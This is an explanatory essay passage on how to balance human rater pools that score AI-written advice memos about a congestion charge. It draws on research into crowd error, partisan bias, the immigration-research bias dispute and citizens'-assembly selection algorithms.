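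*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem is only algebra. It would hold even if the forecasts of the oil price were just the experts' weights in pounds. It also depends on squaring the errors. If everyone errs in the same direction and the penalty for an error rises less and less steeply with its size, picking one person at random is better than averaging. In the fourth pool, a developer who needed a mark within one point of the truth would get it half the time by asking a random rater and never by taking the average. The essay is right about what the theorem can prove, because the theorem describes how errors combine but gives no reason to expect supporters and opponents to err in opposite directions.

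Page also gives a formula for a crowd's expected squared error, which explains the gain from balancing in another way. For *n* people, the expected squared error is *B*² + Var/*n* + Cov × (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *B* is the bias they share, Var is the variance of an individual's error, and Cov is the covariance, or how much two people's errors vary together. In a random pool of ten from the evenly split city, raters' errors are unrelated, so a one-point effect adds 1/10 through the variance term, the square of the 0.32 calculated earlier. In a balanced pool, each seat taken by a supporter makes every other seat slightly more likely to go to an opponent. The covariance is therefore −1/9, which makes the last term −1/10 and cancels the 1/10 from the variance term.

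Balancing cancels bias only if the developer balances the trait that drives the errors. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) reports that demographically diverse groups typically did little better at predictions and estimates than groups of similar people. A person's age or sex may have little to do with whether they overestimate or underestimate a quantity.

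### Errors that both sides make

Balancing a rater pool cannot cancel an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a study in which people's average guess at the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324. Their average guess at the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the true 134. Stafford suggests that people count the famous emperors they can remember, which leads everyone to underestimate, so recruiting equal numbers of people who admire and dislike the Roman Empire would not have corrected the average.

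Adding raters doesn't remove bias either. In *Calorie Estimation From Pictures of Food*, the average guess of ten randomly chosen participants was no less accurate than the average of 1,000. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* describes crowds whose squared error followed the curve *a*/*t* + *b*, where *t* is the number of estimates averaged. As *t* grows, *a*/*t* shrinks, but *b*, the crowd's own bias, stays the same. In an experiment where people guessed numbers of asterisks, both terms were clearly above zero.

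Adding raters can make a shared bias more dangerous, because the result looks more precise. Suppose a memo deserves a 5, raters on both sides overrate it by 1 point on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. A balanced pool of four gives an average of around 6, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the range includes the correct score. With 100 raters, the average is still around 6, but the margin shrinks to about 0.4 and the range no longer includes 5.

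Raters with opposing views are still likely to share one bias when they evaluate AI advice, which is trust in the AI. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated the probability that each was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with a warning that the model was usually but not always correct, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

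Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose again after they had done the research, even on the questions it had got wrong, though the research should have exposed some of those mistakes. Confidence rose less on those questions than on the ones GPT-4 got right, so the research was of some use. Participants' accounts suggest why confidence rose. Many treated a failure to find anything that contradicted the AI as support for it, and one, struggling with a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

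Two attempts to fix this failed. Half the participants also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. They got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would have led a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues also offered the second wave of participants $15 for every correct answer, but they report in the extended version of the paper that confidence in wrong answers still grew.

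Trusting GPT-4 was not foolish, since someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than the participants did. But ratings from people who defer to an adviser mostly repeat the adviser's opinion, so they do little to reveal its mistakes. A comparison group of ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. This hints that reading the AI's answer first suppresses independent judgement, but ten people are too few to establish it.

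The questions were factual and the participants had no political stake in them, so the experiment had no opposing sides to balance and therefore isolates the problem. If 50 supporters and 50 opponents of the charge read a memo that misstates how other cities' traffic responded, and they all assume the AI has its facts right, the mistake raises *c* on both sides. Opponents may search harder for flaws in a memo they dislike, as Mahoney's reviewers did, but they have no such motive when they agree with the memo or when the mistake doesn't affect its conclusion.

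The trust does little harm when a developer compares two memos from the same adviser, since both benefit from it. It matters when she compares the AI's memo with a human consultant's, and hiding who wrote each is an easy precaution. An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests another. Of 192 participants who questioned an AI model about similar problems, half first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other half did, and were right more often when that answer was wrong, though they were not more accurate overall.

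UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction between random and systematic error in a post about human judges in AI debates. Taking more samples can overcome random errors, but judges who are systematically wrong about a question have to be asked different questions. For the memo, that might mean asking raters whether a cited study reports the figure attributed to it, instead of whether the memo is convincing. A reader of the post asked how to measure judges' error rate when many questions have no known answers. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. A developer could do this for a sample of memos to estimate *c*, which she could not estimate from the balanced pool's ratings alone.

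### "The bias cancels out"

The most direct claim for balancing comes from research on misinformation. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked ordinary Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles and averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups, with good results. They argued that most Americans don't care enough about politics to give deliberately false ratings that promote their own side's stories. They added that those who do care enough will probably distort their ratings symmetrically, so "the bias cancels out" in a balanced average.

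For averaged marks, the model gives the same result as Allen and colleagues' argument if the two effects are equal. But they only said symmetry was likely and didn't test it. They cited a study in which telling people that their ratings would affect what social media users see made little difference to how well the crowd identified trustworthy news publishers. That is evidence that few people cheat, but it doesn't show that those who do are evenly matched. To find that out, researchers have to measure *b*₊ and *b*₋ separately.

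Cancelling the bias also isn't enough when raters deliberately distort their scores. Suppose every supporter gives the memo for the charge 10 and the memo against it 1, and every opponent does the reverse. Both memos then average 5.5, so the bias cancels but the averages no longer reflect any difference in quality. Honest raters with strong priors come close to this when they choose between memos, as the 52% in the earlier table shows. If only the opponents distort their scores this way and supporters keep to their usual two-point bias, the memo for the charge averages 4.5 and the memo against it 7.5, a gap of 3 points when the real gap is 1.

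Opposing biases can average well. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an example in which people estimated how common various grocery purchases were. For every product, buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers, because people tend to assume that others are like them. Yet the average of everyone's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true rates.

This is weaker support for balancing than it seems. The correlation would be just as high if every average were 20 points too high, so it can't reveal a bias that all raters share. The numbers of buyers and non-buyers also weren't necessarily equal. Popular products have more buyers, whose high estimates push up the average for the products that deserve it, so the bias may have improved the correlation. Bias among raters of a congestion charge memo wouldn't help in this way unless the more popular policy also happened to be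 the better one.

When the two sides' biases differ in size, equal numbers don't cancel them. If supporters' bias is 3 and opponents' is 1 in the opposite direction, opponents need three times the supporters' weight for the biases to cancel. A counterbalanced pool is also deliberately not a uniform random sample. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show that for such crowds a simple average of the estimates isn't always wise, but some rule for combining them always is. To choose the right weights here, the developer would need to know the size of each side's bias, but she doesn't know this.

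### Why the midpoint need not be true

Anyone who reads the balanced average as the memo's true quality is assuming that the truth lies halfway between the sides. Suppose supporters give a memo for the charge 8 and opponents give it 4. There are several explanations, all of which fit the ratings exactly:

| What the memo deserves | Supporters' error | Opponents' error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 4 too low |
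| 6 | 2 too high | 2 too low |
| 4 | 4 too high | None |
| 3 | 5 too high | 1 too high |

The average is 6 in every row but correct only in the second. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* states more generally that the mean is exactly right when judgements scatter symmetrically around the truth, since each overestimate then has a matching underestimate. The ratings alone can show whether judgements are symmetrical around their own average, but not whether that average is the truth.

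The average of the two sides also shifts when one side becomes more extreme, which gives that side more influence over the score. If a campaign against the charge makes opponents angrier and they start giving the memo 2 instead of 4, the average drops from 6 to 5 even though the memo hasn't changed. The average also changes if the developer recruits opponents from a drivers' protest group one month and from a general panel the next.

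A factual dispute has a right answer, but the average of the two sides' views may miss it. If supporters expect the charge to cut traffic by 20% and opponents expect no change, the midpoint is 10%, and the real figure may turn out to be 3% or 22%. When the sides agree about traffic but disagree about how much a night-shift cleaner's costs should count, the model's *q* may not exist. The memo could deserve 8 by the supporters' standards and 4 by the opponents', with no bias on either side. Averaging the two marks then divides influence equally between the sides. A city might have good reasons to want such a compromise, but the resulting 6 would not measure how good the advice was.

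## Are opposing sides equally biased?

Balancing cancels the prior-agreement effect only when the effect is equally strong on both sides. People's impressions of which side is less fair are a poor guide to whether it is. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues asked 951 American visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was much more biased.

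### Fifty-one experiments on liberals and conservatives

To find out whether either party was right, Ditto and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They defined bias as rating otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's politics than when it challenges them. In a 1979 experiment much like Mahoney's, for example, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to judge the methods of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. On average, participants thought the research was better when it agreed with them. In a 2003 experiment, Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policy and varied which party supposedly backed it.

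The meta-analysis covered only American experiments that included both sides and asked participants to rate the information itself. Ditto and colleagues left out studies that measured only general attitudes to a policy, because a reasonable person's attitude may depend on what the evidence shows. They also left out studies that gave participants substantially different essays for each side, since one essay might simply have been more persuasive.

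Only 11 of the 48 qualifying articles reported enough to calculate each side's bias separately. Ditto and colleagues requested the data for the other 37 but couldn't get it for ten of them. But most of the original researchers weren't comparing the two sides, so they had little reason to hold back a result because one side came out more biased.

Across 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants, the average bias effect was a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Ditto and colleagues concluded that the two sides were equally biased. The pattern was similar across political topics and methods.

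If raters' marks for a memo have a standard deviation of 2 points, these correlations mean that liberals mark the welcome version about 0.97 points higher than the unwelcome one, and conservatives about 1.05 points higher. A rater adds the prior-agreement effect to one version and subtracts it from the other, so the effect is half the gap, or about 0.48 points for liberals and 0.53 for conservatives. A balanced pool of these raters would misstate the difference between two opposing memos by only 0.04 points.

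But an average over many topics can hide large differences on individual ones. Ditto and colleagues describe a theory in which each side's bias on a question depends on how much the question matters to that side, and the differences between sides even out overall. Suppose liberals' effect is 3 points and conservatives' is 1 on half of all topics, and the reverse on the other half. Both sides average 2, yet a balanced pool would get the gap between opposing memos wrong by 2 points on every topic. These errors would cancel across topics, but that doesn't help a city that is asking only about a congestion charge.

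### Could these experiments have found a difference?

In *False Equivalence* (2019), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost rejected the conclusion. They argued that the original researchers chose their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing liberals with conservatives, and in ways that tended to avoid a difference between the two. For instance, an experimenter who wants to demonstrate bias in general has good reason to pick a subject that angers both sides.

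Baron and Jost also denied that the experiments measured an irrational bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro's point that agreement can be a reasonable clue applies here too. Baron and Jost argued that it makes no sense to call people biased without a standard for how accurate or consistent they are. They thought the wider evidence on how people reason favoured liberals.

Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many issues at the heart of American politics. They considered the comparison fair because it gave both sides a similar motive and opportunity to show bias. They had also picked the studies least open to a rational explanation, and they pointed out that most scientists and laypeople would call the results bias. They urged researchers to avoid broad generalisations about the two sides that ignore time and context.

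Balancing a rater pool cancels suspicion of unwelcome advice whether or not the suspicion is reasonable, provided both sides have it equally. The choice of issues matters much more. Ditto and colleagues argue in their defence that the experiments gave both sides similar motives, but a real dispute may not. A driver who would pay $10 a day has more at stake in the congestion charge than a bus passenger who would get home three minutes earlier. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that neither political camp is generally less fair, but a developer can't use it to tell whether the two sides of a local dispute are equally biased.

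Later research hasn't settled the question. Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston reported in 2022 that conservatives were no more prone than liberals to politically motivated reasoning. Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond (2021) used the kind of standard that Baron and Jost wanted. They tested over six months whether Americans could tell true political claims from false ones. Conservatives did worse, partly because the most widely shared falsehoods tended to favour their side. That result is compatible with equal bias, because if everyone is equally quick to believe claims that favour their side, the side favoured by more of the falsehoods in circulation will make more mistakes.

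### Seventy-one research teams and one dataset

Borjas and Breznau's study of immigration researchers is a rare comparison of experts on both sides of one question. Each of the 71 teams first reproduced a published study that had found no link between immigration and public support for social programmes. The teams then extended the analysis in their own way and submitted 1,253 estimates. Each estimate is the change in public support, in percentage points, when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. Most were close to zero, but a tenth were below −7.1 and a tenth were above +5.2.

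After adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 2.7 points higher than those of moderate teams, while anti-immigration teams' estimates averaged 5.7 points lower. A panel with equal numbers of pro- and anti-immigration teams would therefore average 1.5 points below the moderates (half the difference between 5.7 and 2.7). To match the moderates' average, the panel would need about 2.1 pro-immigration teams for every anti-immigration team.

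The moderates' average isn't necessarily correct. Moderate teams may have stayed closer to the published study because their methods were more conventional, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth. The calculation shows only that the midpoint between the two sides differs from the moderates' average.

Even that is uncertain, because only nine teams were anti-immigration. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is 1.5 points for the pro-immigration distance, 3.1 for the anti-immigration distance and 3.1 for the gap between the two groups. Together these give the standard error of the panel's average:

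½ × √(2 × 1.5² + 2 × 3.1² − 3.1²) ≈ 1.9 points.

The 95% range for the average therefore runs from about 5.2 points below the moderates to 2.2 above them. This range includes zero, so these data don't show that the two sides were unequally biased, even if every step of the analysis was right.

The apparent imbalance also depends on the method of analysis. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* gives results for several alternative methods. The last column below is the average of an equal mix of the two sides.

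| Method | Pro-immigration, compared with moderates | Anti-immigration, compared with moderates | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Main analysis | +2.7 | −5.7 | −1.5 |
| Adjusting for the lead author's discipline only | +2.4 | −4.3 | −1.0 |
| Adjusting for every combination of disciplines | +3.8 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| Classing teams by their most statistically skilled member's views | +3.8 | −2.3 | +0.8 |

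Anti-immigration teams are further from the moderates than pro-immigration teams are in three rows, and closer in the other two. In the blind reviews of the teams' statistical models, the pro-immigration teams' scores were furthest from the moderates', averaging −0.33 in standardised units, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and 0.35 for moderates.

A few teams could also account for much of the anti-immigration result. Of the 134 estimates from anti-immigration teams, 16 (11.9%) were large, negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams. A single team could submit 16 estimates. Borjas and Breznau add that some researchers may have concealed anti-immigration views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. If so, some of the teams classed as moderate were not, and the distances in the table are measured from the wrong baseline.

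### The dispute over four teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute that the data show any ideological bias. They reproduced Borjas and Breznau's figures but traced the result to how the analysis handled academic disciplines.

Adjusting for discipline is reasonable in principle. Sociologists and economists learn different methods and may also have different politics, so a difference between pro- and anti-immigration teams might be due to their disciplines. The usual way to adjust is to compare only teams with the same discipline or mix of disciplines.

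If a category contains only one team, there is no other team in it to compare that team with. Suppose a pro-immigration team of sociologists estimates +4 and an anti-immigration team of sociologists estimates −4. A third team favours immigration, has a unique mix of disciplines and estimates −6. If the third team has its own category, the analysis attributes its whole result to that mix of disciplines, and the gap between the sides is 8 points. If all three teams share a category, the pro-immigration average falls to −1 and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

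According to Auspurg and Brüderl, Borjas and Breznau's categories effectively excluded four teams in this way, along with their 80 estimates. These estimates contradicted the claim of ideological bias, and when Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect also lost significance when they kept the original categories but used the outcome measure and weighting from an earlier paper that Breznau co-wrote on the same data.

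Auspurg and Brüderl were also suspicious of the effect because it became clear only after adjusting for discipline. In Borjas and Breznau's own supplement, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is about 5 points (standard error 3) before any adjustment and about 10 points (standard error 4) after adjusting for discipline alone. Statisticians call this suppression, meaning that one variable hides a relationship until the analysis accounts for it. Auspurg and Brüderl, quoted at length in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, say that suppression is rare and often a sign of a badly specified model. They tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two similar ones.

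In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions. In an earlier version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also accused their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, of bias because the pair had re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That record could equally mean that Auspurg and Brüderl choose studies they already doubt.

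The original study contains some evidence against the critics. Using only the lead author's discipline creates a few broad categories, so few should have only one member, and the gap between the two groups was still 6.8 points, with a standard error of 2.8. Borjas and Breznau also ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of them, but they varied different choices from those Auspurg and Brüderl varied. The result with lead-author categories is also weaker when the analysis uses each team's average position instead of sorting teams into groups. Estimates then rise by 1.0 point for each step towards looser immigration laws, with a standard error of 0.6. This is not significant at the usual 5% level.

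In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises relying on such thresholds. He notes that Borjas and Breznau's paper follows a common practice in economics by putting a star beside results at the 10% level, but that a table in their reply unusually extends the star to the 20% level. He would prefer them to say openly that the data are noisy. He adds that an estimate only one standard error from zero is still some evidence of an effect's direction, as long as nobody has selected it for its result.

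By that reasoning, Auspurg and Brüderl's insignificant results don't prove that ideology had no effect. The raw averages fall in the order that bias would produce: +1.4 for pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for moderates and −1.9 for anti-immigration teams. But a finding that depends on how one treats four of 71 teams is weak evidence that ideology shifted the estimates, and it can't show which side shifted them more. The −1.5 points illustrate how equal numbers can fail to balance, but they don't measure how biased either side is.

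### Testing the two sides with matched memos

A developer can measure the prior-agreement effect among her own raters with the method used in Ditto and colleagues' experiments. She writes two versions of a memo that differ only in their conclusion, then randomly assigns half the supporters and half the opponents to each version. If supporters rate the version for the charge 8 on average and the version against it 4, their effect is half the difference, or 2 points. For opponents, she subtracts the average rating of the version for the charge from that of the version against it, then halves the result.

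The two versions have to be equally good, because any difference in quality looks like a difference between the sides. If the version for the charge is better by *d* points, the gaps are:

- supporters' gap in favour of the charge = 2*b*₊ + *d*
- opponents' gap against the charge = 2*b*₋ − *d*

Suppose both effects are 2 points and *d* is 0.5. Supporters' gap is then 4.5 and opponents' is 3.5, so the developer calculates effects of 2.25 and 1.75 and wrongly concludes that supporters are more biased. Adding the two gaps removes *d*, so she can measure the total bias without knowing whether the versions are equally good. But to divide that total between the sides she has to know *d*, and for that she needs the standard of accuracy that Baron and Jost demand.

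It helps to choose a finding that would be plausible in either direction. One version could report that shops in an invented city took in 4% more money after the city began charging drivers, and the other that they took in 4% less, with the labels on a graph swapped as in Mahoney's experiment. A claim that the charge had increased traffic would work poorly because well-informed raters on both sides would have reason to doubt it. The developer could also have neutral raters score both versions and use the gap between the two scores to estimate *d*, though this would add uncertainty.

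Small pools give very imprecise answers. If marks have a standard deviation of 2 points and each rater scores one version, the standard error of a side's effect is 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of raters on that side. For the difference between the two effects it is 2√(2/*n*). The 95% margins of error are:

| Raters on each side | Margin for one side's effect | Margin for the difference between sides |
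|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.2 | ±1.8 |
| 50 | ±0.6 | ±0.8 |
| 200 | ±0.3 | ±0.4 |
| 800 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 |

Using the estimate to correct the scores can therefore make them less accurate. Suppose supporters' effect really is half a point larger than opponents'. With ten raters on each side, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the correction would move the scores further from the truth more often than not. With 50 on each side, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the correction would usually help.

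Asking each rater to score several memos improves precision without recruiting anyone else. If 50 raters on each side each scored one memo from each of eight pairs, four for the charge and four against, the margin of error for the difference could fall from 0.8 to about 0.3 points. The real improvement would be smaller because some raters are more partisan than others, and collecting more scores from the same people doesn't average out that variation. The developer could also run the test on a larger group recruited with the same screener, then apply the result to her small pool. The memos should be about congestion charges, since a side that is fair about parks may not be fair about driving.

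Even a rough estimate can show whether a ranking would survive a correction for unequal bias. Suppose the real memo against the charge leads by 1 point in the balanced average, and supporters' effect is estimated to be 0.1 points larger than opponents'. With 50 raters on each side, the difference between the effects could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.9. Adding it to the measured lead gives a corrected lead of 0.3 to 1.9 points, before allowing for noise in the measured lead, so the memo stays ahead. With ten raters on each side, the corrected lead could be anywhere from −0.7 to +2.9, so the other memo might be better.

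## What if a question divides people along several dimensions?

Suppose a developer recruits six supporters and six opponents of the congestion charge. Five of the supporters and four of the opponents trust traffic forecasts, and the other three raters don't. If trust adds one point to a rater's score for a memo that relies on forecasts and distrust subtracts one, the memo's average rating rises by (9 − 3)/12, or half a point. A dimension is one line of disagreement among raters, and this pool is balanced on support for the charge but not on trust in forecasts. Trust in forecasts is a separate term in the formula for a rating, so having equal numbers of supporters and opponents doesn't cancel it.

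The extra half point doesn't distort the comparison if both memos rely on forecasts, because both gain it. But suppose the memo for the charge relies on a forecast and the memo against it relies on interviews with shopkeepers, which the distrustful raters prefer by the same amount. The first memo then rises from the 6 it deserves to 6.5, and the second falls from the 7 it deserves to 6.5, so they tie. Recruiting 1,200 people in the same proportions would give the same result.

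### Every combination, or each dimension separately

The most thorough remedy is to recruit equal numbers of raters for every combination of views, here three for each of four combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added two-way dimension, so three dimensions need eight groups and seven need 128, which is more groups than most pools have raters. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes the same problem in choosing members of citizens' assemblies and suggests a compromise, such as setting joint quotas for gender and race and separate quotas for income.

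Rare combinations also require more screening. If candidates resemble the original twelve raters, only one in twelve is a supporter who distrusts forecasts, so the developer has to screen 36 people on average to find three.

It is cheaper to set quotas for each dimension separately, known as marginal quotas: six supporters and six opponents, six people who trust forecasts and six who don't. If the effects of the two views simply add up, this is enough to cancel both. But the combinations may still be very uneven, which matters when one view changes the effect of the other. Suppose the only people who mark a memo down are those who both oppose the charge and distrust forecasts, and they take off 4 points. The following pools all meet the marginal quotas:

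| Pool of twelve | Raters who oppose and distrust | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Three of each combination | 3 | −1 |
| Six trusting supporters, six distrusting opponents | 6 | −2 |
| Six distrusting supporters, six trusting opponents | 0 | 0 |

Filling every combination equally keeps this penalty constant without removing it, so pools recruited in March and June would score the memo alike. It also makes bias easier to measure, because if every supporter trusted forecasts and every opponent distrusted them, the developer couldn't tell which view produced a high mark.

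Random selection makes the extreme pools unlikely. If the four combinations are equally common among a large number of candidates, and the developer chooses at random from all the pools that meet both quotas, 92% of those pools will contain two, three or four trusting supporters, and one in 462 will contain none or six.

### Covering three dimensions with four profiles

Designers of experiments often test a carefully chosen fraction of the possible combinations. Suppose the developer adds a third dimension, trust in AI advice. A plus sign means that a rater supports the charge, trusts forecasts or trusts AI, and a minus sign means the opposite. She can recruit equal numbers for four of the eight possible profiles:

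| Profile | Charge | Forecasts | AI | Charge × forecasts | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +−− | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −+− | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −−+ | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An effect tied to one dimension follows that dimension's column, so it sums to zero across the four profiles. An effect tied to two dimensions depends on whether a rater's signs on them match. The product column shows this for one pair, and it also sums to zero. The other two pairs cancel too, because any two dimensions in this design show each combination of signs exactly once. An effect tied to all three dimensions has the same sign in all four profiles, so it stays in the average in full.

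For example, suppose that people who oppose the charge, distrust forecasts and distrust AI take 4 points off a memo, and nobody else does. In a pool with all eight profiles, they are an eighth of the raters, so the average falls by half a point. The four profiles in the table don't include them, so the average doesn't fall. In a pool with the other four profiles (−−−, −++, +−+ and ++−), they are a quarter of the raters, so the average falls by a full point.

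Experimenters often assume that three-way effects are small. That assumption may be riskier for raters than for chemical processes, because a person's suspicions can reinforce one another. But it greatly reduces the number of profiles needed when there are many dimensions. With seven dimensions, eight profiles are enough to cancel every one-way and two-way effect, although seven of the 35 possible three-way effects remain.

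The four-profile design is also worse for measuring bias than for cancelling it. Its supporters of the charge all have matching views on forecasts and AI, while its opponents all have mismatched ones. The developer therefore can't separate the effect of supporting the charge from any effect of having matching views.

### Why some profiles are hard to find

Some profiles are rare even when the dimensions are unrelated. If 30% of residents oppose the charge, 25% distrust forecasts and 20% distrust AI, only 1.5% will do all three, and finding three of them will mean screening about 200 candidates.

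Correlation between dimensions can make some combinations even rarer. When two dimensions each split the population evenly and have a correlation of *r*, each of the two matching combinations contains (1 + *r*)/4 of the population and each of the two mismatched ones contains (1 − *r*)/4. At a correlation of 0.8, the matching combinations contain 45% each and the mismatched ones 5% each, compared with 25% for every combination when there is no correlation.

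In most of the 99 countries covered by World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014, culturally right-wing people did not tend to be right-wing on economics too, although party politics might suggest that they would. The comparison pairs questions on sexual morality, immigration or working women with questions on welfare or the ownership of business. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views went with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58% of countries, and with right-wing economic views in only 7% to 21%. The rest showed no clear relationship. Right-wing cultural views went with left-wing economic views even more often in formerly communist countries.

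Two opposing forces plausibly explain this. Parties combine cultural and economic positions, and people who follow politics closely learn these combinations. But people who value security and stability tend to prefer both traditional norms and a state that protects their income, which puts them on the right culturally and on the left economically. People with less education and lower incomes lean the same way. Right-wing cultural and economic views tend to go together, though only slightly, among politically engaged people in richer and more culturally liberal countries.

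The average correlations were small, so a developer recruiting from the general public should usually be able to find all four combinations of cultural and economic views. Recruiting through political groups will be harder, because their members are more likely to have adopted all of one party's views. Which profile is scarce also differs between countries, so quotas that were easy to fill in one may be impractical in another. If the developer can't fill a profile in the four-profile design, she can try the other four profiles, which cancel the same effects.

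### How citizens' assemblies choose their members

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected residents to discuss public policy, and their organisers often balance six or seven dimensions. The organisers usually invite thousands of people, of whom perhaps 2% to 5% respond, and choose members from these volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisers set a lower and an upper quota for each feature, such as 19 to 21 women in an assembly of 40.

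Quotas that cover several dimensions are mostly marginal, meaning that each dimension has its own targets, because there are far too many combinations to fill. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, selected 110 people by age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural home, and attitude to climate change. Even without the "other" categories, the categories in its table of members produce 4,608 combinations.

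Finding any group that meets all the quotas can be difficult. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always solve the general problem quickly, even with only three features. The older algorithms that Flanigan and colleagues examined chose volunteers one at a time and were designed to avoid people whose selection might make a quota impossible to meet later. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, used one called LEGACY. LEGACY usually found a valid panel but gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat, particularly those with many features that were over-represented among the volunteers.

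Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses among whole panels instead. It builds a list of panels that meet every quota and gives each a probability of selection. It sets these probabilities to maximize the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers, then the second-lowest, and so on. When no further panel would improve the result, it draws one panel from the list by lottery. In one assembly with 312 volunteers for 35 seats, the average chance of selection was 11.2%. The lowest chance for any volunteer was at most 0.32% under LEGACY and at least 6.7% under LEXIMIN.

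The developer of a rater pool has less reason to give every candidate a fair chance, and LEXIMIN doesn't solve her problem of representing combinations of features. In the one assembly where Flanigan and colleagues checked groups defined by two features, such as young women, LEXIMIN represented them about as accurately as LEGACY did. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found in a simulation that an algorithm that only filled quotas gave people too little chance of being selected if they belonged to several groups that seldom volunteer.

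*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents a newer algorithm that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. The result is the same as drawing names at random again and again until a panel meets the quotas, which would take far too long. The algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to contain a wider range of combinations than those from LEXIMIN and similar algorithms, which choose among only a few panels.

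De Azevedo and Gölz also tested how well a panel represents a dimension that the organisers have not balanced. They removed one category, such as age, from the quotas and checked how often the chosen panel would still have met the quotas for that category. Panels chosen by their algorithm did so more often than panels chosen by the LEXIMIN type. A developer can run the same check by asking candidates how much they trust forecasts, leaving their answers out of the quotas and seeing how evenly the chosen panel is divided on the question.

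LEXIMIN is also easier to exploit by lying. De Azevedo and Gölz report that earlier work showed people who lie about their features can raise their chance of selection under LEXIMIN almost to certainty as the number of volunteers grows. They proved that their own algorithm limits such gains as far as possible, under certain assumptions. Limiting them matters for a rater pool because a developer can't verify a volunteer's claim to distrust forecasts.

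Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, point out that each new quota reduces the number of valid panels, until there may be none left. This limits all of these algorithms, but a gap between the lower and upper quotas helps. A developer who would accept five to seven supporters in a pool of twelve has more room to balance trust in forecasts than one who insists on six. However, two-point effects could then shift a memo's average by a third of a point.

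### Balanced on climate concern, short of Conservatives

Most assemblies set quotas only for demographics, but some climate assemblies also set them for attitudes, because people who worry about the climate are more eager to attend. Herefordshire, a rural English county, held a climate assembly in 2022, and 520 people volunteered for its 48 places. According to Participedia's *Herefordshire Citizen's Climate Assembly* (2023), 73.8% of the volunteers described themselves as "very concerned" about climate change, compared with 34% of those selected.

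A resident still complained to the local newspaper that members had preconceived ideas. Tom Lord, the Sortition Foundation's director, replied that the organisers had asked about climate concern to correct for who signed up, and had reserved places for less concerned people. Equality by Lot reproduced his reply in *Sortition Foundation answers criticism regarding the Herefordshire Climate Assembly* (2023).

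But they had no quota for party. *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* (2024) used a follow-up survey to compare members' politics with the county's, and found significantly fewer Conservative voters than a politically representative assembly would have had, so the quota for climate concern had not balanced party politics. In three later climate panels, Conservative voters were also less likely to volunteer than supporters of left-leaning parties. These findings don't establish that more Conservatives would have changed the recommendations, but people who are equally worried about the climate can easily disagree about whether to tax driving.

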